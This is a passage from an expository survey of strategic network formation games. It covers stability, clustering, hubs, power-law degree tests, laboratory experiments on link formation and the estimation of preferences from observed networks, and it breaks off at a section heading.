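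The guarantee exceeds the random level only if K is below √n, and agents in some stable networks have more links than that. In the Brouwer–Haemers graph, each of the 81 agents has 20 links. Every link lies in exactly one triangle, and any two unlinked agents have six neighbours in common. An agent's 20 neighbours form 190 pairs, of which 10 are linked, so the clustering coefficient is about 0.05. A random network with as many links would have a coefficient of about 0.25.

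This network is pairwise stable for σ(x) = x². A new link would save each of the two agents it connects 1 and cost each of them 2. An agent that drops a link saves 2, but its link to the third member of the triangle is then in no triangle, so the cost of that link rises from 4 to 9. The agent pays half of the increase, or 2.5, and is one step farther from the agent it dropped, which adds 1. Its total cost therefore rises by 1.5. Melnichenko also reports stable networks whose average clustering tends to 0 as the number of agents grows. So even when lower link costs within triangles ensure that almost every link belongs to a triangle, most of an agent's friends may not know each other.

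The guarantee also depends on both ends of a link paying for it. Melnichenko studies a unilateral version in which the agent who creates a link pays its full cost. A star whose centre pays for every link is then a Nash equilibrium whenever σ(2) is at least 1, although it has no triangles and all its links are bridges. A link between two leaves would make two of these bridges much cheaper, but only the centre pays for the bridges, so neither leaf has a reason to pay for the new link. If σ(2) is above n − 2 and σ(3) is at least 2σ(2), this star is the only equilibrium.

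Distances are shorter in the unilateral version. An agent can buy links to both ends of an existing link, which creates a triangle and costs at most 2σ(2), however far away the two ends were. These two links bring the agent at least as close to everyone as a single link would in the classical game at a price of α = 2σ(2). Melnichenko can therefore reuse the theorem of Demaine and colleagues to show that the diameter is bounded by a constant whenever σ(2) is below n^(1−ε)/2 for a fixed positive ε. Long chains are possible in the bilateral game because links require consent and shared payment, which also produce the game's triangles.

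### Stability does not determine the degrees

The theorems' only restriction on the degree distribution is that at most three agents can have a single link. The theorems don't imply a power law. Stable networks include the fan, where one agent is linked to everybody and the rest have two links, and the Brouwer–Haemers graph, where everyone has the same number of links.

For σ(x) = x², the network of four hubs is stable however the triangles are divided among the hubs, as long as each hub has at least one. A hub that drops its link to another hub saves 2 in link costs, but its total distance to other agents rises by at least 3, because it moves a step away from that hub and from both outer agents in each of that hub's triangles. A link between two outer agents attached to different hubs would cost each of them 4.5 and shorten each one's total distance by only 3. With 1,000 triangles, each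 hub can have 250 triangles and 503 links, or the hubs can have 1, 9, 90 and 900 triangles and 5, 21, 183 and 1,803 links, respectively. Both networks have 2,004 agents and a diameter of 3.

Any regular pattern in the degrees must therefore come from how agents reach a stable network. Bilò and colleagues show that agents may never reach one, even if every move benefits everyone who makes it. In an example with five agents and σ(x) = 1.5x, agents A, B and C form a triangle, D is linked to A and B, and E is linked only to B.

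- B drops its link to D, which saves 1.5 and lengthens one distance by 1.
- D and E now have one bridge each. They link to each other, which costs each of them 0.75 more than before and brings them 2 steps closer together.
- B and D link again. This costs D nothing, because its other two links become cheaper, and it costs B 0.75. Each saves 1 in distance.
- D drops its link to E, which saves 1.5 and lengthens one distance by 1.

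The network is now the same as at the start, and the agents can repeat these moves forever. When Bilò and colleagues simulated the game with agents who always make their best available move, the process almost always ended in a stable network.

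## Can rational choice explain why a few agents have very many links?

In most of the games discussed so far, stable networks can have almost any degree distribution, and the hubs in hyperbolic navigation games come mainly from the agents' positions. The best evidence that choices alone can produce a realistic distribution comes from simulations of the social network creation game, in which Bilò and colleagues let agents change their links one at a time until the network was stable. In some other games, a few agents provably have very many links, but the resulting networks are far more regular than real ones.

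### How the simulated agents build a network

The simulations start from a ring or a random tree. At each step, a random agent makes the single change that lowers its cost most, either dropping a link or adding one that the other agent accepts. The run ends when no agent can lower its cost this way, and nearly every run reached that point.

If the ends of a link would be x steps apart without it, the link costs σ(x) = 18x^p, where p ranges from 1 to 4. Closing a triangle therefore costs each end 36 at p = 2 and 72 at p = 3. (The factor 18 is twice the base-2 logarithm of 1,000, with the logarithm rounded down to 9. The same rule gives 22 for 3,000 agents, but the published plots for that size also state 18.)

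The first shortcuts appear mainly because the model assigns high costs to links on long cycles, and have little to do with wanting to be close to others. In a ring of 3,000 agents at p = 2, each agent's two links cost it about 162 million in total, because the ends of each link would be 2,999 steps apart without it. The agent's distances to all the others add up to only 2.25 million. Its best move is to link to an agent about a third of the way round the ring, which puts its links on shorter cycles and lowers its total link cost to about 54 million.

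To measure clustering, Bilò and colleagues ran the process 20 times with 1,000 agents. Average clustering in the final networks was high and tended to rise with p. To measure degrees, they used 3,000 agents, and the distributions looked like power laws. Melnichenko gives the fitted exponents as −2.1, −2.3, −2.5 and −2.5 for p = 1, 2, 3 and 4, all within the range usually quoted for real networks.

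Agents with more links had lower clustering. An agent with k links had a clustering coefficient close to 2/k, about twice the minimum that stability guarantees when p is at least 1.71. A coefficient of 2/k means k − 1 links among the agent's k neighbours. For an agent with 20 links, about 19 of the 190 pairs of neighbours were linked. Many real networks show the same inverse relation between degree and clustering.

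### Comparison with three online networks

Bilò and colleagues compare two of their networks with data from Facebook, Advogato (a site for free-software developers) and Hamsterster (a site for hamster owners).

| | Game, p = 2 | Game, p = 3 | ego-Facebook | Advogato | Hamsterster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,039 | 2,280 | 1,348 |
| Links | 18,059 | 6,019 | 88,234 | 5,251 | 6,642 |
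| Diameter | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Average distance | 3.69 | 5.17 | 3.69 | 3.85 | 3.2 |
| Average clustering | 0.415 | 0.67 | 0.617 | 0.287 | 0.54 |
| Average links per agent | 12 | 4.0 | 43.7 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| Most links of any agent | 72 | 55 | 1,045 | 148 | 273 |

The simulated networks are small worlds in the stronger sense. Random networks with the same number of links would have clustering of about 0.004 at p = 2 and 0.001 at p = 3. The theorems guarantee much less than the simulations show. For σ(x) = 18x^p, they allow a diameter of up to 74 at p = 2 and 146 at p = 3, and guarantee average clustering of only about 0.08 and 0.25. The short distances in the table therefore result from how these agents reached a stable network, and other stable networks of the same game could have much longer distances.

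No value of p matches any of the real networks on every measure. At p = 3, the game has the same diameter as Advogato and nearly the same number of links per agent, but more than twice the clustering. At p = 2, it is closer to Hamsterster in links per agent but has lower clustering.

The model differs most from the real networks in its hubs. Its best-connected agent has 6 times the average number of links at p = 2 and 14 times at p = 3, compared with 24 times in ego-Facebook, 32 in Advogato and 28 in Hamsterster.

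The Facebook figure is weak evidence of how unequal degrees are on Facebook as a whole, because of how the data were sampled. The ego-Facebook data set, which Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec published in *Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks* (2012), joins the friendship networks of ten people. Each network consists of one of these people, all their friends and the friendships among those friends. The ten people are therefore linked to everyone in their own network, and the node with 1,045 links is one of them. Most of the friends' other friends are missing from the data. The sampling also raises clustering, because a friendship between two friends of the same central person always completes a triangle.

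Bilò and colleagues describe their comparison networks as snippets of online social networks, so the Advogato and Hamsterster figures may also depend on what was left out. Even so, both samples have much larger hubs than the simulated networks, despite being smaller.

### Do the simulated degrees follow a power law?

The size of the largest hubs also casts doubt on the fitted power laws. If those laws held for everyone with two or more links, then among 3,000 agents about 20 would have more than 72 links at p = 2, and about 14 would have more than 55 at p = 3. No agent in the two networks in the table has that many, so the fitted lines can describe only part of each distribution. Because no agent has more than 72 links, the range is also short, and many other distributions would look much like a power law over it.

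The need for consent helps explain why the hubs stay small. At p = 2, each link that closes a triangle adds 36 to an agent's costs. A well-placed agent is already close to most others, so it refuses most new links because they rarely shorten its distances enough to offset that cost. In Melnichenko's simulations of the unilateral version, where nobody can refuse a link, one agent typically ended up linked to everybody. Each of the others wants a link to this central agent, to be close to everyone else, and a second link that puts the first in a triangle.

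The result also depends on the starting network. Sparse random networks lead to much the same outcome as rings and trees, but Bilò and colleagues report that a star gives "drastically different results". A fan does not change, because it is already stable. Bilò and colleagues conclude that the starting network must have few links and long distances. They justify this by arguing that people in a young social network know few others and make more connections over time. But the simulations include all 3,000 agents from the beginning, whereas real social networks also grow as new people join.

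No one has proved that the process leads to a power law, or even that it usually stops. Bilò and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that it leads to realistic networks with high probability. The evidence so far consists of simulations with one family of cost functions and a few thousand agents, although Bilò and colleagues say that similar functions give similar results.

### How do researchers test for a power law?

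A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Bilò and colleagues support their claim with such plots and fitted lines, which was long the usual method. But other distributions can look nearly straight too, such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of links follows a bell curve.

In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset applied stricter tests to nearly 1,000 networks. A network is scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. They fitted the power law only above a minimum degree, because real distributions rarely follow one among nodes with few links. They then tested whether deviations from the fitted curve were larger than chance would explain, and whether an alternative such as the log-normal fitted better. Only about 4% of the networks met their strictest criteria. For most networks, a log-normal fitted at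 least as well as a power law, and social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

Ivan Voitalov and colleagues objected in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019) that these tests look for an unrealistically exact power law. Suppose the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−2.5) × (1 + 5/k). The second factor is 2 at k = 5 but only 1.05 at k = 100, so the distribution approaches a power law as k grows. With enough data, a test for an exact power law above some modest degree will still reject this distribution. Voitalov and colleagues count such distributions as power laws and estimate their exponents with methods from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations. By this standard, scale-free networks are not rare.

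The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. A strict definition excludes networks for small deviations that may not matter. A looser one describes what happens as degrees grow without limit, so no finite network can show whether it holds.

Later work has mostly found more power laws than Broido and Clauset did. In *How rare are power-law networks really?* (2020), Artico and colleagues used a test that allows for dependence between the degrees in a network and classified almost 65% of the networks they tested as having a power-law tail. In *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2021), Serafino and colleagues examined how the degree distribution changes with network size in about 200 networks, because any finite network cuts a power law short. After accounting for this cut-off, they found that many of the networks were consistent with a power law.

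This last approach would suit the social network creation game, because anyone can rerun the simulation with more agents. If the exponent is −2.5, the best-connected agent should have about 4.6 times as many links when the population is ten times as large. Bilò and colleagues show degree distributions for only one population size. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to say that their agents end up with quite unequal numbers of links than that those numbers follow a power law.

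### When popular agents cost more

Game theorists have also tried to explain unequal degrees by changing what agents pay for or what they want. In preferential attachment, popular nodes attract new links. Chauhan, Lenzner and colleagues (2017) assume almost the opposite in *Selfish Network Creation with Non-Uniform Edge Cost*, where popular agents are expensive to link to. In their unilateral game, the buyer of a link pays a price equal to the number of other links that the agent at the far end has. Agents still want a small sum of distances, and there is no link price α.

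Even with such prices, the star is a Nash equilibrium if its centre buys all the links. The centre gets them free because the leaves have no other links. A leaf would gain nothing by buying a link to another leaf, since it would pay 1 and save 1.

The star is not stable if a leaf pays for its own link to the centre. With seven agents, this link costs the leaf 5 and its distances add up to 11, for a total cost of 16. If it instead bought links to the other five leaves for 1 each, it would be 1 step from each of them and 2 from the centre, for a total cost of 12. In this model, a celebrity can reach many unknown people cheaply, but the unknown people would rather link to one another than pay for a link to the celebrity. On social media, the followers usually create the link.

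The prices keep distances very short. Suppose agent a is four steps from agent b, who has k links. Agent a would pay k for a link to b, which would bring it 3 steps closer to b and at least 1 step closer to each of b's k neighbours, saving at least k + 3. Agent a therefore always gains from buying the link, and no equilibrium has a diameter above 3. As b gains links, a link to b becomes more valuable as well as more expensive. Chauhan and colleagues also prove that the price of anarchy is bounded by a constant. Nobody has proved this for every link price in the classical sum game.

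They point out that people mostly make new contacts nearby, so they also study agents who can link only to others within a given number of steps. With a limit of four steps, the diameter is still at most 3. For a limit of three steps, Melnichenko proves a bound of 5. With a limit of two, the best known bound is of order √n, although Melnichenko's experiments suggest the true maximum is 5.

These theorems do not determine the degree distribution, and agents' improving moves may never reach an equilibrium. Melnichenko considers the constant diameter unrealistic and suggests requiring both agents to consent to a link, or making link prices rise faster with an agent's popularity.

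### Web pages that compete for visitors

Links on the web have a direction. A page's owner chooses its outgoing links, but the page can receive any number of incoming links without the owner's effort or consent. According to *Traffic-driven model of the World Wide Web graph*, the number of incoming links follows a power law with an exponent of about −2.1. The number of outgoing links also varies widely, but very high numbers are much rarer than under a power law, since a page has limited room for links.

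*The Web Graph as an Equilibrium* (Kouroupas, Markakis and colleagues, 2015) models web pages as agents who choose their outgoing links and how likely visitors are to click on each. A page's payoff is its traffic multiplied by its quality. PageRank measures traffic as the share of time that a surfer who keeps following links at random would spend on the page. Quality represents what a visit is worth to the site, for example in reputation or advertising income. Quality depends on the page's content and its links, so a page may gain by sending visitors elsewhere.

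If quality is a concave function of a page's choices, which roughly means that improvements bring diminishing returns, the game always has a Nash equilibrium in which no page randomises between strategies. In experiments, the equilibria had features "broadly consistent" with the real web. An earlier paper, *Experiments with an Economic Model of the Worldwide Web* (Kouroupas, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2005), models authors, users and search engines as selfish, and its experiments also produced power laws.

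The evidence that both models produce realistic statistics comes from experiments, as it does for the social network creation game. In the 2015 model, pages also differ in content quality from the start, so some of the inequality in popularity may come from these assumed differences rather than from the choice of links.

The answer depends heavily on the payoff. *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues, 2026) discusses a game by Catalano and colleagues in which agents choose outgoing links only to maximise their own PageRank. A page divides its importance equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a page with many outgoing links is worth little. Agents do best by linking to those who will send visitors straight back. Equilibrium networks tend to split into small separate groups, with no hubs to connect them. The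 2015 model avoids these reciprocal equilibria.

### The law of the few

Hubs can also emerge among identical agents if people want information and can either gather it themselves or get it from others. Andrea Galeotti and Sanjeev Goyal study this choice in *The Law of the Few* (2010). Each agent decides how much information to gather and whom to link to. It needs nobody's consent for a link, and both ends then share what they have gathered. As Arieli and colleagues summarise the result, a small set of hubs gathers the information in every strict equilibrium, and everyone else links to them. (An equilibrium is strict if every change would make the agent who made it worse off.)

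For example, suppose a unit of information costs 1 to gather and a link costs 3. Each agent wants 12 units in total, because any further unit would be worth less than it costs. Nobody pays for a link to someone with fewer than 3 units, because gathering that many units directly would cost less. In a strict equilibrium, each hub must have more than 3 units, and the hubs together have 12, so there can be at most three hubs, however many agents there are.

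In one such equilibrium, three hubs gather 4 units each and are linked to one another, and everyone else buys a link to each hub. An ordinary agent spends 9 on links instead of the 12 it would spend gathering the information itself. With a million agents, each hub has 999,999 links and every other agent has three.

The theory does not determine which of several identical agents become hubs, but a tiny difference between agents can. If one agent can gather information slightly more easily than the rest, it wants slightly more than 12 units. Agents linked to it then have all the information they want, so they stop gathering their own. A large difference in degree therefore need not reflect a large difference in ability.

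### Every equilibrium has a core

Arieli and colleagues proved a similar result in September 2026 for agents who want to be central in the network. Their measure of centrality counts walks, which are sequences of links that may visit the same agent more than once. An agent's benefit is the weighted number of walks that start from it, and longer walks never count for more than shorter ones. Each agent can buy links at a fixed price c without the other agent's consent.

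Every Nash equilibrium of this game is a core-periphery network. The members of the core are linked to everybody, and there are no other links. The core may be empty, which leaves no links, or may include everyone, which makes the network complete. A star has a core of one agent.

In their proof, Arieli and colleagues show that if the network is not complete, there is an agent j to whom nobody else has bought a link. The agents to whom j has bought links form the core. If another agent i is not linked to the whole core, it could copy j by buying the missing links. It would then have more short walks through these links than j has. Since the links are worth their price to j, they are worth more than their price to i. So in an equilibrium everyone is linked to the whole core.

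The same idea rules out links between two agents outside the core. If some of these agents had bought such links, j could buy links to all the recipients and would gain more from these links than the current buyers gain from theirs.

The size of the core is less certain. The table applies the conditions of Arieli and colleagues to ten agents when a walk of length k is worth 0.1^k.

| Size of the core | Links per core member | Links per other agent | Equilibrium at link prices |
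|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty network) | – | 0 | from 0.121 |
| 1 (star) | 9 | 1 | 0.153 to 0.209 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.199 to 0.243 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.269 to 0.288 |
| 10 (complete network) | 9 | – | up to 1.33 |

At a price of 0.2, four of these networks are equilibria, but their total payoffs differ greatly. The agents' benefits minus their link costs add up to 81 in the complete network but only 1.2 in the star. Arieli and colleagues prove that the network with the highest total payoff is always either empty or complete, so a core-periphery network is never best for the agents as a group.

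This result about hubs is much stronger than those from the classical games because it covers every equilibrium. But a core-periphery network has at most two degrees, whereas real networks also have many nodes between the extremes. Its hubs are linked to everyone, which is plausible for ten banks but not for a social network with millions of members. The theorem also relies on a fixed link price and agents who cannot refuse a link.

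In a model by König and colleagues, which Arieli and colleagues discuss, agents form links over time to become more central, and the result is a less rigid pattern called a nested network. If one agent in a nested network has more links than another, it is linked to all of the other's neighbours (apart from itself). Core-periphery networks are the simplest kind, but nested networks can have many different degrees. This step-by-step process therefore allows for agents between the core and the periphery, whereas the Nash equilibria of Arieli and colleagues exclude such agents.

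## Do people form the links that the models predict?

Researchers have measured existing networks with hundreds of millions of members and have watched people choose links, mostly in laboratories. The observed choices are a stricter test of the games than the existing networks, which are weak evidence either way because much simpler models produce the same short distances.

### Distances, triangles and hubs on Facebook

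In 2011 Facebook had about 721 million active users and 69 billion friendships. *Four Degrees of Separation* (2011) reports an average distance of 4.74 between two users. According to *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011), 92% of pairs were within five steps of each other and 99.6% within six. The remaining 0.4%, about a million billion pairs, were farther apart, so the diameter was larger than six. By 2016, when Facebook had grown to 1.59 billion active users, its own researchers put the average distance lower, at 4.57.

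Equilibrium isn't needed to explain the short distances between Facebook users, since a random network would have had even shorter ones. The average user in 2011 had about 191 friends, and 191 to the fourth power is more than a billion, so four random steps are enough to reach nearly everyone. The average distance would be about 3.9. Unequal numbers of friends don't change this much. *An Agent-Based Model of Message Propagation in the Facebook Electronic Social Network* (2016) describes a smaller artificial Facebook, in which a program gave each node a realistic number of friends and paired the nodes at random, and the average distance was 4.0.

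A random network of Facebook's size and density would have a clustering coefficient of about 0.0000003, but *A Walk in Facebook* (2009) found an average of 0.16 in a sample of users. Facebook is therefore a small world in the stronger sense, with high clustering as well as short distances, although the random rewiring of Watts and Strogatz can also produce this combination. Well-connected people in the sample also have many more triangles around them than the social network creation game predicts. In the simulations of Bilò and colleagues, an agent with k links has a clustering coefficient of about 2/k, which is below 0.05 for anyone with more than 40 links. In the Facebook sample, average clustering varied with the number of friends but stayed between 0.05 and 0.35.

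Facebook also has hubs, users with far more friends than the average or median user, but *A Walk in Facebook* found that the degrees do not follow a power law. The site limits people to 5,000 friends, so no user could be the centre of a very large star.

### A game for six degrees of separation

Samoylenko, Aleja and colleagues argue in *Why are there six degrees of separation in a social network?* (2023) that self-interest does explain why distances stay near six however large the network is. Besides Facebook, they cite average distances of 3.4 on Twitter and about 6 among 240 million users of Microsoft Messenger.

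The agents in this model want to be intermediaries. Each pair of agents at distance d creates a benefit f(d), which falls as d rises. The model divides this benefit equally among the pair's shortest paths, and every intermediary on a path receives that path's share. An agent pays c for each link it creates, and the agent at the other end cannot refuse it.

When there are a million agents, with f(d) = 1/d and c = 10, no two of them are more than six steps apart in an equilibrium. The proof has two parts.

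- Some agent has at least 34 links. If nobody had more than 33, at most 33² + 1 = 1,090 agents would lie within two steps of anyone, counting the agent itself. It would then be possible to pick 918 agents of whom no two are within two steps of each other. One of them could buy links to the other 917 for 9,170 and become the only agent between each of some 420,000 pairs. Any earlier path between such a pair through this agent had at least six links, so each pair is now worth at least 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 more to it. The total gain of about 140,000 far exceeds the cost.
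- Everyone is within three steps of that agent. If someone were four or more steps away, a link would put the hub between that person and each of its 34 or more neighbours. Each of these pairs would bring it at least 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.3 more than before, or 10.2 in total, and the link costs only 10.

In general, the theorem holds in large networks if c is below a fixed multiple of the cube root of the number of agents. With f(d) = 1/d and a million agents, the limit is about 12.

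Distances can stay this short even if agents don't want to be intermediaries. Demaine and colleagues showed that at such low link prices, agents in the classical sum game, who simply want to be close to others, are at most five steps apart.

Samoylenko and colleagues write that the diameter will be "exactly 6", but their theorem only gives an upper limit. They do not prove that connected equilibria exist, though one is easy to construct at these prices. Suppose 24,390 of the million agents are hubs, and each buys a link to all 975,610 others, who buy none. Any two non-hubs then have one shortest path through each hub. A hub's benefit from its links just covers their price. If it bought only some of them, it would make a loss, because the number of pairs it connects falls faster than the number of links. One more agent who copied the hubs would also lose. This network is a Nash equilibrium,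 but it looks nothing like a social network, since it has a diameter of 2 and no triangles, and everyone has at least 24,390 links.

The simulations use a different game, in which agents can add links but never drop them. Each simulation starts from a network grown by preferential attachment, and a link costs 0.15√N, where N is the number of agents. With 10,000 agents, a link costs 15, while the theorem covers costs only up to about 2. Samoylenko and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which assumes that the starting network already has a large hub. In the simulations, an agent with at least √N/2 links buys a link to anyone more than three steps away. The starting networks contain agents with about 2√N links, so this rule alone ensures that everyone ends up within three steps of a hub.

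The average diameter was indeed 6 at every network size, over 10,000 runs each. When the same number of links was placed at random instead, the diameter kept growing with the logarithm of N, so it matters where the new links go. But the 6 comes from doubling the three steps written into the rule.

In a further set of runs, the starting networks had a power-law degree distribution and a clustering coefficient of about 0.5. Afterwards the degree distribution was nearly the same, and clustering was about 0.42. Samoylenko and colleagues conclude that their mechanism is compatible with the other features of social networks. That description is fair, because the triangles and most of the hubs came from the starting networks and the agents only preserved them.

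The game has two further weaknesses as an account of Facebook. It limits the distance between every pair of people, while on Facebook only 99.6% of pairs are within six steps. A Facebook friendship also requires both people's consent, so a hub cannot form links on its own.

People do seem to respond to the incentive itself. *Brokerage* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment that paid intermediaries in two ways. When participants earned money for being on shortest paths, theory predicted hubs and distances that do not grow with group size. When only unavoidable intermediaries earned money, it predicted rings and growing distances. The participants built networks in line with both predictions.

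### Small groups in the laboratory

Most experiments on link formation use the unilateral game of Bala and Goyal. In the one-way version, only the player who forms a link receives what the other player has, including what the other player gets through their own links. In the two-way version, both players benefit.

Callander and Plott (2002), in *Principles of Network Development and Evolution*, tested one-way links with twelve groups of six people. The model predicted a ring, in which everyone buys one link and receives everything. Eight groups settled, meaning they chose the same network three rounds in a row, and all eight networks were Nash equilibria. This is very unlikely to be chance, since there are over a billion possible networks. Six of seven groups settled when people could adjust their links continuously during a round, but only two of five did when everyone chose at once. People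 often passed up the choice that would earn them the most immediately, and some seemed to accept losses to show the others which links to form.

*It's all about connections* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2003) compared the two versions with 160 students in groups of four, who formed 600 networks in all. Each student earned 10 points for every person they could reach at any distance, including themselves. With one-way links, the ring formed in 41%, 52% and 49% of networks at link costs of 5, 15 and 25. Groups also learned, as the share of one-way networks that were equilibria rose from 13% in the first period to 83% in the last.

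When two-way links cost 5, the only strict equilibrium is a star whose centre pays for every link. None of the 120 networks formed this star. When links cost 15, the only strict equilibrium is a network with no links, which did not occur either.

With two-way links, groups that found an equilibrium mostly did not keep it. They stayed in equilibrium for another period in 42% of cases at a cost of 5 and 11% at a cost of 15, compared with 82% to 100% with one-way links. Uncertainty about who should be the centre does not explain this, because these groups had already found an equilibrium. Falk and Kosfeld think fairness is a large part of the explanation. In the ring everyone earns the same, while the centre of the star earns 25 points and the others 40. People were more likely to change their links when the differences in payoff had been larger, even allowing for whether their previous choice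 had been the best available.

Indifference between choices may also have contributed to the instability. Nearly all the one-way equilibria were strict, so a player who deviated from one earned less. None of the two-way equilibria were strict, so at least one player always had another choice that paid just as well, and some groups may have drifted away for that reason. The statistical test does not distinguish a unique best choice from one of several.

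In *In Search of Stars*, Goeree, Riedl and Ule (2007) made payoffs depend on distance, which brings the experiment closer to the games in which agents want to be close to everyone. Their 234 participants played in groups of six for 30 rounds with two-way links. A link cost 24 points, and a person was worth 16 points to a direct neighbour, 12 at two steps, 9 at three and so on. When everyone was alike, a star in which each outer person paid for one link was an equilibrium, but the groups never reached an equilibrium in a total of 210 rounds. Some other groups had a member whose links cost only 7 points, a member who was worth twice as much to others, or both.

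| Group of six | Stars in the last five rounds, types known | Stars in the last five rounds, types hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 2 of 35 | – |
| One member with cheap links | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| One member worth twice as much | 15 of 20 | 25 of 30 |
| One of each | 19 of 20 | 18 of 30 |

A valuable member solves the problem of who should be the centre and narrows the gap in payoffs. Around an ordinary centre, each outer person earns 40 and the centre 80, while around a valuable one the outer people earn 56. But these effects can't be the whole explanation, because stars around a member with cheap links were rare, even though that member stands out just as clearly. If that member pays for the whole star, the centre earns 45 and the others 64, which is about the same ratio. The reason may be that each person who links to a valuable member buys one link and profits from it at once,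 whereas a member with cheap links has to buy five and then earns less than everyone else.

This fits the theory of the law of the few, in which a small advantage decides who becomes the hub, except that in the laboratory the advantage had to be large. Other rewards for the hub also help. In *Superstars Need Social Benefits*, Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2013) found that groups reached equilibrium more easily, and were better at staying there, when people gained something from each link they received.

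Friendship usually needs both people's consent, but fewer experiments include this requirement. In *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, Carrillo and Gaduh had groups of six form links by mutual agreement. The groups tended to reach a pairwise stable network when one existed, and tended not to settle when none did. When there were several stable networks, the groups usually reached one with high payoffs. These results give some support for using pairwise stability in the bilateral games, at least with six people who can see the whole network.

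### Groups of fifty

Keeping track of a network is much harder in a group of 50 than in a group of six. In *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had groups of 10 and 50 build networks in six-minute rounds. Participants could add or drop links at any time, and the first minute did not count towards their pay. In the two-way version, benefits fell by a tenth with each step of distance, and simulated agents that always made their best immediate move nearly always formed a star.

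| Two-way links | Star of 10 | Groups of 10 | Star of 50 | Groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.96 | 2.8 |
| Links bought per person | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Share of highest possible total payoff | 100% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

In the groups of 50, the theory predicted distances well but the exact network badly. These groups had short distances, few spare links and very prominent hubs, but they did not form stars. Turning one of their networks into a star would have taken about 45 changes on average, each adding or dropping one link, while a group with no links at all would need only 49. Roughly 30 of the star's links were in place, along with about 25 others.

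With one-way links, the small groups came close to the predicted ring and earned 91% of the possible total. The groups of 50 earned 37%, mainly because their networks broke into parts. This is unsurprising, since one missing link breaks a ring. Many people in the large groups also linked to whoever had the most links, which often makes sense when links are two-way but usually doesn't when they are one-way.

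Three differences may explain why these groups came so much closer to a star than those of Falk and Kosfeld. Continuous time gave people many chances to correct themselves. The predicted star was also different, because the outer people pay for the links and the centre earns the most, 451 points against 308 in a group of 50. And participants saw only their own payoffs, so any dislike of inequality would have affected their choices less. Group size doesn't explain the result, because the groups of 10 did well too.

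People competed to become the hub. In the large groups, the best-connected person typically bought a great many links early on, apparently to attract others, and dropped them later. These people averaged about −60 points over the paid period, while someone who bought no links would have had at least 10. Standard equilibrium analysis doesn't capture this competition, because it describes only the network that remains when everyone has stopped changing links.

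In a related experiment, *Connectors and Influencers*, people chose both how much information to gather and whom to link to, as in the law of the few. Groups again created a star, and in large groups its hub gathered far too much information and earned little. When everyone could see everyone's payoffs, hubs in large groups often became pure connectors, who had the links but left the gathering to others. According to the Keynes Fund, a Cambridge economics fund, earlier experiments with groups of 4 and 8 had typically contradicted the theory, while in groups of 50 the least active 80% gathered only a fifth of the information.

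### What can one network reveal about preferences?

Experimenters set the costs and benefits of links in the laboratory, but researchers who study networks outside it have to infer them from the links people have. Some researchers follow a network from its beginning. Girard, Hett and Schunk (2014), in *How individual characteristics shape the structure of social networks*, studied friendships among newly arrived students and found that people tend to link to others who resemble them. More often, researchers only have data from a single point in time.

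Angelo Mele's *A structural model of dense network formation* (2017) shows how a snapshot can be enough. As *Network Data* (2019) explains, agents in this model meet in pairs, one pair at a time. At each meeting they look at the current network and form, keep or drop their link, depending on its value to them and on a random element.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, a link is worth −4 plus 0.1 for each friend the two have in common. If the value is x, the usual assumption about the random element gives a probability of e^x/(1 + e^x) that they link. This is 1.8% for two people with no common friends, 12% with 20 common friends and 50% with 40. If the meetings continue for long enough, the probability of finding the group in any particular network is proportional to

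e^(−4 × number of links + 0.1 × number of triangles).

The triangles appear in the formula because a new link completes one triangle for each common friend. Statisticians call this an exponential random graph model, and they used such formulas for decades without deriving them from a theory of choice. The researcher looks for the two numbers, here −4 and 0.1, that make the observed network most probable. One network is enough to estimate them because 100 people form 4,950 pairs, and the researcher can compare pairs that have many common friends with pairs that have few.

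*A Behavioral Micro-foundation for Cross-sectional Network Models* (2026) applies a model of this family to friendships among lawyers, using data collected by Emmanuel Lazega. The lawyers preferred ties that formed triangles with colleagues in the same type of practice, and they found a tie with a co-worker more attractive the more mutual friends they had. The study also simulates letting one person impose a tie on another while preferences stay the same, a change similar to moving from the bilateral game to the unilateral one.

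These estimates favour the social network creation game's assumption that links between friends of friends are more worthwhile, over a fixed link price for everyone, but they cannot show why such links form more often. Common friends may make a friendship easier to maintain or more enjoyable, or they may introduce people who would otherwise never have met. Three people who resemble one another are also likely to be friends for that reason alone, which can be mistaken for a preference for triangles.

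Multiple equilibria make the inference harder. Other econometric models treat the observed network as an equilibrium of a game played once, and in these models the same network can fit many preferences. In the classical sum game, for example, a star whose centre buys all the links shows only that the link price is at least 1. The same preferences can also lead to different networks, since six agents at a link price of 3 may form a star or a double star. To say how probable each is, the researcher must add an assumption about how groups choose between equilibria, or accept a range of possible preferences.

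Mele's random element removes this difficulty in principle, because the process can move from any network to any other and has only one long-run distribution. In practice, the process may take far too long to reach that distribution. With the preferences in the example, the group can stay in either of two situations for a very long time. In one, about 2% of pairs are friends and hardly any pairs have friends in common, so new friendships rarely form. In the other, more than 99% of pairs are friends and each pair has about 97 friends in common, so nearly every friendship lasts. The first is much more likely under the long-run distribution, but a group that started out dense would stay dense. A researcher who observed that group and assumed it had reached the long-run distribution would greatly overestimate how much its members like friendship.

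More basically, these estimates usually leave out a motive that agents have in the games. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) lists the usual ingredients of an exponential random graph model as links, triangles, stars and links between similar people, all of which concern an agent's immediate surroundings. Agents in the network creation games care about their distance to everyone, and a model must include that motive before anyone can estimate its strength.

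## Do communication networks look like equilibria?

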